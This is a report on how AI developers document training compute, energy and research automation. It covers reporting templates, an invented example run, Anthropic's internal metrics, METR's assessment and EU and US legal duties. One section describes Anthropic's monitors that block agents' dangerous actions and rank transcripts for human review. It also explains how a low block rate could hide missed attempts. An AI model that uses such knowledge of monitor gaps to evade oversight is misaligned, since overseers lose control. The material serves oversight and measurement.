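### What existing templates contain

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and describes its developer, date, version, type, intended uses, data and test results, with the results ideally broken down by groups of people. Model cards were meant to show where a model works badly and for whom, so the original design had no field for compute, hardware or energy. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) still lists model cards among the documentation templates in its handbook.

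NeurIPS asks about compute in question 8 of the checklist that authors must include with every paper. Authors answer yes, no or N/A and add a sentence or two of justification. Under the guidelines, they should give the type of processor, the memory, the compute for each experiment and an estimated total, and disclose whether the whole project took more compute than the paper's experiments. *TRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process tables, refers in its answer to an estimate of the total and notes that this leaves out preliminary experiments, but doesn't say how much compute they took. The question doesn't specify a unit, so one paper can answer in chip-hours and another in FLOP.

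The computer vision conference CVPR introduced a longer form in 2026. Authors must describe their hardware and confirm their answers. Everything else is optional, including a breakdown of development compute into items such as hyperparameter searches and failed experiments. NeurIPS announced similar reporting in an early edition of its 2026 handbook, but a later edition dropped that paragraph from the instructions to authors.

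The *Model Documentation Form* in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed of these templates. It sets a unit and a minimum precision for most quantities.

| Field | Model cards | NeurIPS question 8 | CVPR form | EU form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and dates | Yes | No | Paper number, submission date | Yes |
| Parent model | No | No | No | Yes |
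| Architecture and parameters | Model type | No | Total parameters (optional) | Architecture, total parameters |
| Data quantity | Description only | No | Samples and passes (optional) | Size of the dataset |
| Hardware and hours | No | Yes | Hardware (hours optional) | Chip-days and calendar days |
| Number format | No | No | Optional | No |
| Compute | No | Each experiment and total, no fixed unit | Training and development (optional) | One total in FLOP |
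| Energy | No | No | No | Megawatt-hours |
| Pretraining loss | No | No | No | No |
| Capability scores | Metrics the developer chooses | No | One metric against a baseline (optional) | No |
| Method of estimation | No | No | Counting tool (optional) | Yes |
| Uncertainty of the compute figure | No | No | No | No |

The EU form doesn't collect enough information to check the compute figure entered on it. Beam's developers would enter 501 billion total parameters and, on the most natural reading of the form, 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. Putting those numbers into 6ND gives 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 12 times the actual figure for pretraining, because the calculation needs active parameters and tokens processed, and the form has no separate fields for them.

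### The fields of a run report

The precision and tolerances below are part of the proposal.

| Field | What to write | Permitted estimate | Monitoring question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and dates | Developer, model name, report version, start and end of each stage | None | Which run do the figures describe? |
| Parent model | Name and version of any model it started from, learned from or merged with | None | Does another report already include some of this compute? |
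| Architecture | Type, total and active parameters, context length | Parameters within 5% | Does the compute figure fit the model? |
| Data | Tokens processed and distinct tokens, by stage | Within 5% | How much came from more data, and how much from repetition? |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips, chip-hours, calendar days, provider, country | Job records or invoices | Who can carry out such a run, and where? |
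| Number format | Bits per number, and the share of operations in each format | Main format alone if it covers 95% | Which peak speed applies? |
| Compute | FLOP for each item, to two significant figures | Any stated method, with a range | How fast is compute growing, and is the run near a legal threshold? |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours, and which equipment the figure covers | Rated power × time, marked as an estimate | How much electricity does training need? |
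| Loss | Bits per byte, dataset, context length | None | How good is the base model for its compute? |
| Capability | Index score and version, tools, limit on output tokens | Score with its interval | What can the finished model do? |
| Method and uncertainty | For each figure: measured, calculated or estimated, and a 90% range | Judgement, with a reason | How much weight can the figure bear? |

**Related models.** Developers often release several models that share a base model. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate such families, or their developers, rather than each model. It is simplest to write one report for the base model and a shorter one for each descendant that names the base model as its parent and lists only the additional compute. Adding up the compute in these reports gives the total for the family without counting the base model twice. *TechOps*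 (2025), a set of documentation templates for the AI Act, similarly has the documentation of a fine-tuned model refer to that of the original.

**Hardware.** A run report should state the type and number of chips used in that run. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, gives no credit to a developer that names only the hardware it generally uses, or names the chip without the number. The report should list every type of chip, whereas CVPR lets authors enter only the most-used configuration and describe the others in a comment. Groups that rent from several cloud companies have to combine records in different formats, and CSET has suggested that providers issue usage reports in a standard format.

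**Purchased computation.** A group that generates training data with another company's closed model can't count the operations used. Casper and colleagues would let the group make a reasonable estimate, for example from the market price of compute. The group knows exactly what it paid, so the report should include that amount and let monitors convert it to operations themselves.

**Energy.** A figure in megawatt-hours means little unless the report states whether it covers the chips, the servers or the whole building. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) argues that a carbon figure alone is insufficient because others can't reproduce it. It proposes a table that includes the server model, the location, how heavily the run used the hardware, and the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the building's total energy divided by the energy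 that reaches the computing equipment.

If a report doesn't give the energy used, outsiders have to estimate it from the chips' rated power. Epoch AI multiplies that power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and, for 2025, by a PUE of 1.08. For the example run's 1,024 chips, rated at 700 watts each, this gives 1.4 megawatts, or about 1,120 megawatt-hours over 33 days. Suppose the servers' meters recorded 620 megawatt-hours. Adding 8% for the building gives 670 megawatt-hours, so the outside estimate would be two-thirds too high, mainly because the hardware rarely draws its full rated power.

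**Test conditions.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has a template that separates details shared by many tests from those specific to each one. A run report can likewise state the model version, tools and token limit once, then list any exceptions.

**Method.** Epoch AI estimates the compute of some models from their benchmark scores when the developers disclose little. Using those estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores would be circular, so Epoch AI's database records the estimation method and lets researchers filter them out. The database's confidence grades are a less useful example for a run report. "Likely" means within a factor of ten and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, and a single grade reflects whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is most uncertain. A developer knows much more about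 its own run and can give a separate range for each figure.

### The report for the example run

In this filled-in report, the group logged chips and power only during pretraining. The whole run is invented, including the dates, ranges and index scores.

| Field | Entry | Basis and 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Example-32B, report version 1.0, 1 July 2026 | Recorded |
| Dates | Pretraining from 1 March to 3 April 2026 | Recorded |
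| Parent model | None; another organisation's open model wrote the synthetic data | Recorded |
| Architecture | Dense transformer, 32 billion parameters, all active; context of 4,096 tokens | Recorded |
| Pretraining data | 6.0 trillion tokens processed, 5.0 trillion distinct | Logged |
| Reinforcement learning data | 1.2 trillion tokens generated, all used for learning | Logged |
| Pretraining hardware | 1,024 H100s, 33 days, 811,000 chip-hours, one data centre | Logged |
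| Reinforcement learning hardware | Not recorded | – |
| Number format and utilisation | 16-bit; MFU of 40% against a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Calculated |
| Compute: pretraining | 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6ND, without attention; ±5% |
| Compute: recomputation | 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP | One extra forward pass; ±5% |
| Compute: discarded branches | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP | Job records since October 2025; ±50% |
| Compute: synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, data not public | Tokens × parameters; ±30% |
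| Compute: reinforcement learning, generation | 7.5 × 10²² FLOP | 2N per token; ±10% |
| Compute: reinforcement learning, learning | 2.25 × 10²³ FLOP | 6N per token; ±10% |
| Energy: pretraining | 620 MWh for the servers, without cooling | Server meters; ±3% |
| Energy: reinforcement learning | Not recorded | – |
| Loss | 0.705 bits per byte on a private text of 9 million bytes | Measured on the base model |
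| Capability | 128 with up to 10,000 output tokens per task, 130 with up to 100,000; no tools | Measured; ±2 points |

The 6ND figure omits attention, which would add about 4% for a model of this shape at 4,096 tokens. That is within the stated 5%, so the group can leave attention out as long as the report mentions the omission.

A rough estimate of a small item is almost always better than leaving it out. The estimate for discarded branches could be wrong by half, but even if every item were wrong by its full margin in the same direction, the total of 2.18 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be off by about 12%. Leaving out the discarded branches because nobody had measured them would be certain to make the total 9% too low.

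A monitor can also tell from the "not recorded" entries which figures can't be cross-checked. The monitor can use the chips and hours to confirm the pretraining figure, but the reinforcement learning figures depend entirely on the token counts.

### A short version and a frontier version

Most academic experiments don't need such a table. *Position* (2026), a paper on the environmental footprint of open-source models, proposes one line of text for conference papers and a small data file to accompany the model. Its example is a four-hour fine-tune of Llama 3 8B on a single chip, and it estimates that filling in the file takes under five minutes. The line gives the chip, the hours, the energy, the carbon, the water and the parent model, but not FLOP. A version for monitoring could read:

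> We fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with QLoRA in 16-bit precision on one A100 (80 GB), using 4 chip-hours. The run took about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, estimated to within a factor of two from chips × time at an assumed 40% utilisation. It used 1.8 kWh, estimated from rated power. These figures exclude preliminary runs, which took about 10 chip-hours.

This line would also answer most of NeurIPS's question 8. A factor of two is a wide margin, but it covers any utilisation between 20% and 80%, and an experiment of this size uses less than a millionth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting operations would be more precise, though 6ND would be too high here. QLoRA leaves the original parameters fixed, so the software can skip calculating how to change them, which saves about a third of the operations.

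*Position* also shows why a report should state the method behind a label such as "measured". Its data file distinguishes measured values from estimates and marks the energy figure as measured, but the paper calculates that figure by multiplying 400 watts by four hours and adding 10% for the building.

The report on a frontier run should include the full table and several additions. The developer should report each cluster separately, with its goodput and utilisation, because a single average can hide a large error in one of them. The report should also give token counts for reading, writing and learning in reinforcement learning, and test scores at more than one token limit. If the developer trained several candidates and released one, the report should give the number of candidates and their compute. It should also name anyone outside the training team who checked the figures.

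### Data files and prose

Monitors who follow hundreds of models need reports that software can read. CVPR collects its answers in the fields of a PDF and warns authors not to "flatten" the file, which would turn the answers into a picture of a form. A plain data file avoids this problem. The entry for the example run's discarded branches could look like this:

```
item: discarded_branches
flop: 2.0e23
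low: 1.0e23
high: 3.0e23
basis: estimated
method: job records since 2025-10-01
```

Software can then check the arithmetic before anyone publishes it. Such a check would have caught an error in the CVPR form's sample values, which include 4 × 10¹² FLOP for a forward pass, 50,000 training samples and 100 passes through the data. The form's own formula multiplies these together and then by three, which gives 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The sample answer for training compute is 1.2 × 10¹⁵, which is the result when the 50,000 samples are left out. An author who used that answer to judge whether their own was reasonable would be badly misled.

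Menus can also create false answers. One completed CVPR form has every compute total blank but still lists a tool for counting FLOP, probably because that tool was the menu's default. Every field in a run report should start empty.

A run report should also explain why a field is blank, with separate entries for "not applicable", "not recorded" and "withheld", because a monitor needs to tell these cases apart. In the NeurIPS checklist, N/A can mean either "not applicable" or "not available", and the EU form uses it both for a model that has no parent and for energy use that the developer can't estimate.

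Prose is still necessary for the method and for anything unusual, such as a change of cluster halfway through the run. It is probably best to keep the numbers in a data file, with a short comment for each, and use software to generate the table that people read. If a group writes the file and the table separately, their numbers will eventually differ.

### Exact values and ranges

The *Model Documentation Form* gives different readers different levels of detail. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, sees the number of parameters and the training compute to two significant figures. National authorities see a range for the parameters and only the order of magnitude of the compute. For the example run, they would see 15 to 50 billion parameters, 5 × 10¹² distinct tokens, a training time of one to three months and 10²⁴ FLOP. If they assumed the model processed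 each token once, they could calculate that pretraining used between about 4 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a roughly fourfold range.

Ranges protect commercial secrets, and an order of magnitude is enough to separate a small model from a frontier one, but it is too coarse for following trends. If training compute grows 5× a year, it takes about 17 months to rise by one order of magnitude, so someone monitoring only these figures could miss a sharp change in growth for more than a year. The form also doesn't specify whether 9 × 10²⁴ should be reported as 10²⁴ or as 10²⁵, which is the EU's threshold.

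Rounding can introduce large errors even in the more detailed fields. The AI Office receives chip-days to only one significant figure. The example run's 33,800 would become 3 × 10⁴, which is 11% too low, and in the worst case the error is about a third. Reporting two significant figures keeps the error below 5%. A group that insists on giving a range should make the upper end no more than twice the lower end, and should say which side of any legal threshold the true value falls on.

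### Public and confidential fields

Developers don't have to publish the EU form, but some of its information may have to appear in the summary of training content that they must make public. The European Commission's code also encourages them to consider publishing some or all of the form. A run report could have a public part and a confidential annex for regulators or auditors. The public part would contain the model's identity and parent, the itemised compute with its ranges, the energy, the loss and the capability scores. The annex could contain the parameters, the token counts, the exact location of the data centre and the details of each cluster.

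Developers have to choose the public fields together, because some reveal others. Anyone who knows that the example run's pretraining took 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that the model has 32 billion active parameters can divide the compute by six times the parameter count to get the token count, 6 trillion. A group that wants to keep its token count secret therefore has to withhold the parameter count too, or publish only a combined compute total.

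If the group publishes a hash of the annex, it should first add a long random string to the annex. Otherwise, an outsider who knew the layout could try every plausible pair of parameter and token counts until one produced the same hash. With two-figure numbers, there are only a few thousand pairs within any realistic range.

### Corrections and new versions

Anthropic corrected the public estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet by contacting one writer. A run report is a better place for a developer to make such corrections. The EU form has a date and a version number, and companies that sign the code commit to updating the documentation and keeping old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. Developers should also keep old versions of public reports publicly available, because researchers will already have used the old numbers.

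Suppose the example group finds a forgotten cluster in its job records, and the compute for discarded branches rises from 2.0 to 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The group would publish version 1.1 of the report with the old value, the new value, the date and the reason for the change. If the group instead trained the model further, the first report would still be correct. The new model would need its own report, which would list Example-32B as its parent and count only the additional compute.

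A single software error can require many groups to correct their reports. When NVIDIA's researchers found the wrong formula in Megatron-LM, every compute figure that relied on it became suspect. Each report should therefore name the software that counted the operations and its version, so that a monitor who learns of such an error can find the affected reports and ask for corrections.

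## Reporting on a company's whole research effort

A run report covers one model and the work that led to it, but research groups also do a lot of work that leads to no reported model. Suppose the group behind the example run used a total of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for research between October 2025 and June 2026. Its run report lists 2.18 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nearly half of its research compute would go unreported.

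At a leading company the gap is probably much wider. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would cost about $140 million. That is 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by You's estimate. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but some funds thousands of smaller experiments, which nobody would document one by one, and models that the company uses internally and may never release. AI systems also do a growing part of the research, and a run report has no field for recording that.

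In September 2026 Anthropic published three measures of its research as a whole: how much of it AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company described its methods in detail so that other companies could take the same measurements. Anthropic calls the figures a snapshot and expects them to change if companies coordinate to slow down, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged.

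### The share of research that AI leads

The first measure rates work on Epoch AI's proposed scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, and people only supervise.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how people carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model rated AI's contribution. In August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher,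 and none as fully autonomous.

Rating tasks is probably better than counting output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that engineers were producing eight times as much code but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But a Claude model that rates Claude's work is a weak check, since the two may share blind spots.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. If Claude was just short of leading many kinds of task in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all past the cut-off within a few months. A company should therefore publish the share of work at every level, not only the share above one cut-off. People already base forecasts on these numbers, although a few months of one company's self-rated data is weak evidence for such predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI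 in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes near full automation by the end of that year.

### The oversight of agents

Agents are AI systems that work in many steps, often by running commands on the company's computers. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems checks their actions before they happen and blocks or changes dangerous ones. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that this system had blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 that month.

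A second system reviews transcripts of what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. People read only about one flagged transcript in 2,000, so whether they see the important ones depends heavily on how well the system ranks them.

These figures show how much the monitors do but not how well they work. A low block rate could mean that agents rarely attempt anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses most of what they attempt. A company that improved its monitor might well report more blocks and look worse as a result. To find out why its block rate is low, a company could plant known bad actions among ordinary ones and report what share the monitor caught.

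### The allocation of compute

For the third measure, Anthropic tallied its compute use from 13 to 20 July. About 6% of research compute went to safety work and about 12% to AI-driven research. Wheatley reports that the company regards compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A tally of chip use does depend less on a model's judgement than the automation ratings do. But someone still has to assign each job to a category, and a test of whether a new model deceives its users could reasonably count as safety work or as model development.

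Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6% is a poor measure of how much effort goes into safety. Tracking the share over time would be more useful, but one week is too short a baseline. If safety work used 6 units out of 100 and the company then moved 50 more units from serving customers to a new pretraining run, the safety share would fall to 4% even though safety work still used 6 units. A quarterly average would smooth out most such swings.

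The 12% for AI-driven research is compatible with the 26% of work that Claude led, even though the first is lower. The two figures cover different months, and tasks such as writing code or analysing results can take a lot of staff time but very little compute.

### Staff time and capital share

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and recommends using several together, because none tracks automation perfectly. Its metric for compute distribution is close to Anthropic's third measure, and two others cover things Anthropic's measures leave out.

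Capital share is the part of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing equipment, rather than labour. It should rise if AI takes over work from employees, but it would also rise if the same employees trained larger models. A monitor would also need the compute distribution to tell which had happened.

Data on staff time are harder to collect but probably more informative. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could free researchers to spend more time on oversight, but that they might instead use that time to make models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight. Records of how they divide their hours would show which is happening, and Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations build software to track this. Logged hours would probably be better evidence than staff surveys. METR (2026), in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, concluded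 that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the framing and granularity of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share metrics that are commercially sensitive or touch on employees' privacy with only auditors or key government officials. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, potentially with totals for the whole industry. They list compute distribution and capital share among the most promising candidates for such reporting. Research institutes could meanwhile use public sources to estimate compute distribution and the number of researchers.

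Industry totals are less useful in a field with so few large companies. If only two report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. A total can also hide a company that does little safety research. If four companies used equal amounts of research compute, and three used 10% of it for safety while the fourth used 1%, the industry figure would be about 8%. Regulators would need each company's figure even if the public saw only the total. Anthropic has chosen to publish its own allocation, which suggests that at least broad percentages are not too sensitive to release.

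### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much more than those three measures. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and benchmark scores for released and unreleased models. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

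METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

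Mowshowitz reports that the estimate was about 1.7 in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, and rose to 1.9 when recent unreleased models were added. Mowshowitz thinks that without those models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong, but the figure of two depends on METR's overall judgement, which is based partly on secret information.

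**Redactions.** Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it didn't want confidential details to help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which serves the same purpose as a "withheld" entry in a run report.

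The table shows where the gaps are, but readers still can't judge whether they would have drawn the same conclusions. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is missing, although one of METR's most consequential findings is that nothing obvious would stop further acceleration in the coming year.

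Comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows some of what redaction can hide. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

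The public wording was accurate as far as anyone knows, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company's analysis supported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Requiring companies to publish a central estimate and a range, as in a run report, would have prevented the misunderstanding without exposing technical secrets.

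### How much of the speedup AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, which is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was then catching up with OpenAI in reinforcement learning. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but this does not rule out the compute used for experiments.

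Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this research compute deserves much of the credit. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose staff become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

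where labour includes work by AI. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles research compute to match, progress also doubles. The extra labour contributes a factor of 1.46 and the extra compute a factor of 1.37, a split of 55 to 45 on a logarithmic scale. Applied to METR's 80%, this leaves AI with 44% of the acceleration.

The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. If research compute had risen to only 1.4 times what it would otherwise have been, and progress had still doubled, compute would account for 22% of the doubling and labour for the other 78%. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing its research compute for each quarter as a multiple of an earlier quarter's, without revealing the absolute amount.

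Part of the disagreement would remain even then, because it concerns what counts as a cause. If Anthropic gave its researchers more compute only because AI had supplied more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the ideas nor the extra compute, and METR's 80% could be right. Tadepalli's split is more useful to a government that wants to know what would slow progress, and Tadepalli takes it as an argument for regulations that restrict research compute.

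### What another company would have to define identically

If a second company followed Anthropic's methods, or those of Chan and colleagues, its figures might still not be comparable with the first company's. The numbers in this table are invented, except for the rate of one block in 47,000 actions and the 6% for safety.

| Measure | What to define identically | How much the choice can matter |
|---|---|---|
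| Share led by AI | The list of tasks and the weight of each | If AI leads 4 tasks in 10 but they take 10% of the hours, the share is 40% or 10% |
| Blocked actions | What counts as one action | One block in 47,000 actions is about one in 470 jobs if each job takes 100 actions |
| Compute for safety | The total that the share refers to | 6% of research compute is 3% of all compute if half of the chips serve customers |
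| Staff time | Whether reviewing AI-written code is coding or oversight | With 10 hours of writing and 20 of reviewing in a 40-hour week, coding takes 25% or 75% |
| Capital share | Whether pay includes company shares | With $8 billion of compute and $2 billion of salaries it is 80%; another $2 billion in shares makes it 67% |

The companies would also need a common rater. If Claude rates Anthropic's work and an OpenAI model rates OpenAI's, a difference between the results could come entirely from the raters. Outside evaluators working inside both companies could rate a few hundred tasks from each by hand and publish how often their ratings matched the models' ratings. This would keep the task descriptions confidential.

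Speedups are hard to compare across companies because they depend on the baseline period. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. OpenAI's scores accelerated during 2024, when its first reasoning models appeared, so a baseline with the same dates would include much of that gain. OpenAI would then show a smaller speedup than Anthropic even if both were now improving their models equally fast. It would be better if each company reported the date and index score of every model, including unreleased ones, and let monitors choose the baseline.

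## Meeting legal duties to report

Most of the reporting described so far is voluntary, but some is now required by law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document the compute used for training and to notify the European Commission when that compute passes a threshold. California and New York use compute to decide which developers their AI laws cover, but neither law requires developers to disclose the figure.

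### The EU AI Act

The Act's basic duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. *Article 53*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the developer to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. *Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, which include compute, training time and energy use. The EU form is one way to provide this information.

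Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and architecture, don't have to produce this documentation. They must still publish a summary of the training content.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 51* presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. The notice must include information showing that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. The developer can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can designate other models based on their capabilities or impact.

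Suppose a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100 days at a steady pace. It passes 10²⁵ on day 5, so the notice is due by day 19 at the latest. It is probably due earlier, because developers allocate compute in advance, as the Act's preamble notes (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). A developer that has reserved the chips already knows the run will pass the threshold, so the two-week deadline could pass before training begins.

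These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

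### US state and federal rules

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained model whose training used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

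A developer that releases such a model must publish a transparency report. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions on use, and the developer's website and contact details. It doesn't have to give the compute, data, hardware or energy used. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

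SB 53's opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but an analysis by the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A compute total in FLOP would have been one of the easier items to standardise.

New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with a new state office. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is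 already open and that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November.

The registration statement lists the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but includes nothing about training. However, the new office can make rules, and the Act lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. So it could probably require a compute figure without a new law. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

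At the federal level, a 2023 executive order came closest to requiring reports on training runs. It made companies tell the government about planned and ongoing work on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Heim, 2024, *(Training) Compute Thresholds*). They also had to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in March 2026 Cooley described the states as acting "in the absence of federal legislation".

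A second executive order, from December 2025, could weaken the state laws. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not suspend those laws by itself, so developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress overrides them.

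The table compares the main duties. The EU fines come from *Article 101*.

| | EU documentation | EU notification | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | General-purpose model, roughly 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| What to measure | Compute, training time, energy | Cumulative compute | Compute, only to find out whether the law applies; large developers also assess catastrophic risk | Same as California |
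| Recipient | AI Office, national authorities | Commission | Public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal risks | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services for incidents, internal risks and registration |
| What the public sees | Summary of training content, no compute | List of models with systemic risk | Transparency report; large developers' safety frameworks | Same, plus a list of registered developers |
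| When due | On request | Within two weeks | Transparency report by release; internal risks every three months; incidents within 15 days | Same, but incidents within 72 hours; registration by 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only; $1,000 a day for failing to register |

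### Two runs under these laws

The example run took 1.45 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the Commission's narrower count, more than ten times the guideline figure for a general-purpose model. If the group offers the model in the EU, it needs the documentation unless the model is released openly. The cumulative count, 1.60 × 10²⁴, is about a sixth of the threshold for notification. The state laws don't apply, because even the highest total for the run, 2.18 × 10²⁴, is about 2% of their 10²⁶ threshold.

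| Duty | Example run | Run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Yes, unless released openly | Yes, even if released openly |
| EU public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| EU notification | No | Yes |
| State transparency report | No | Yes, on release |
| State incident reports | No | Yes |
| State safety framework and summaries of internal risk | No | If revenue exceeds $500 million |
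| New York registration | No | If revenue exceeds $500 million |

At $2 per chip-hour, the larger run would cost about $280 million. Investors could provide that to a company with hardly any revenue, which would not meet the revenue test for a large developer. The company would still have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the civil penalties in both state laws apply only to large developers.

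The 2023 executive order would have covered the larger run. It would also have covered the example run if the group had trained the model mainly on biological sequences.

### What regulators learn and what the public learns

None of these laws makes a compute figure public. The EU requires authorities to keep the technical documentation confidential. California and New York exempt incident reports and assessments of internal risk from their public records laws.

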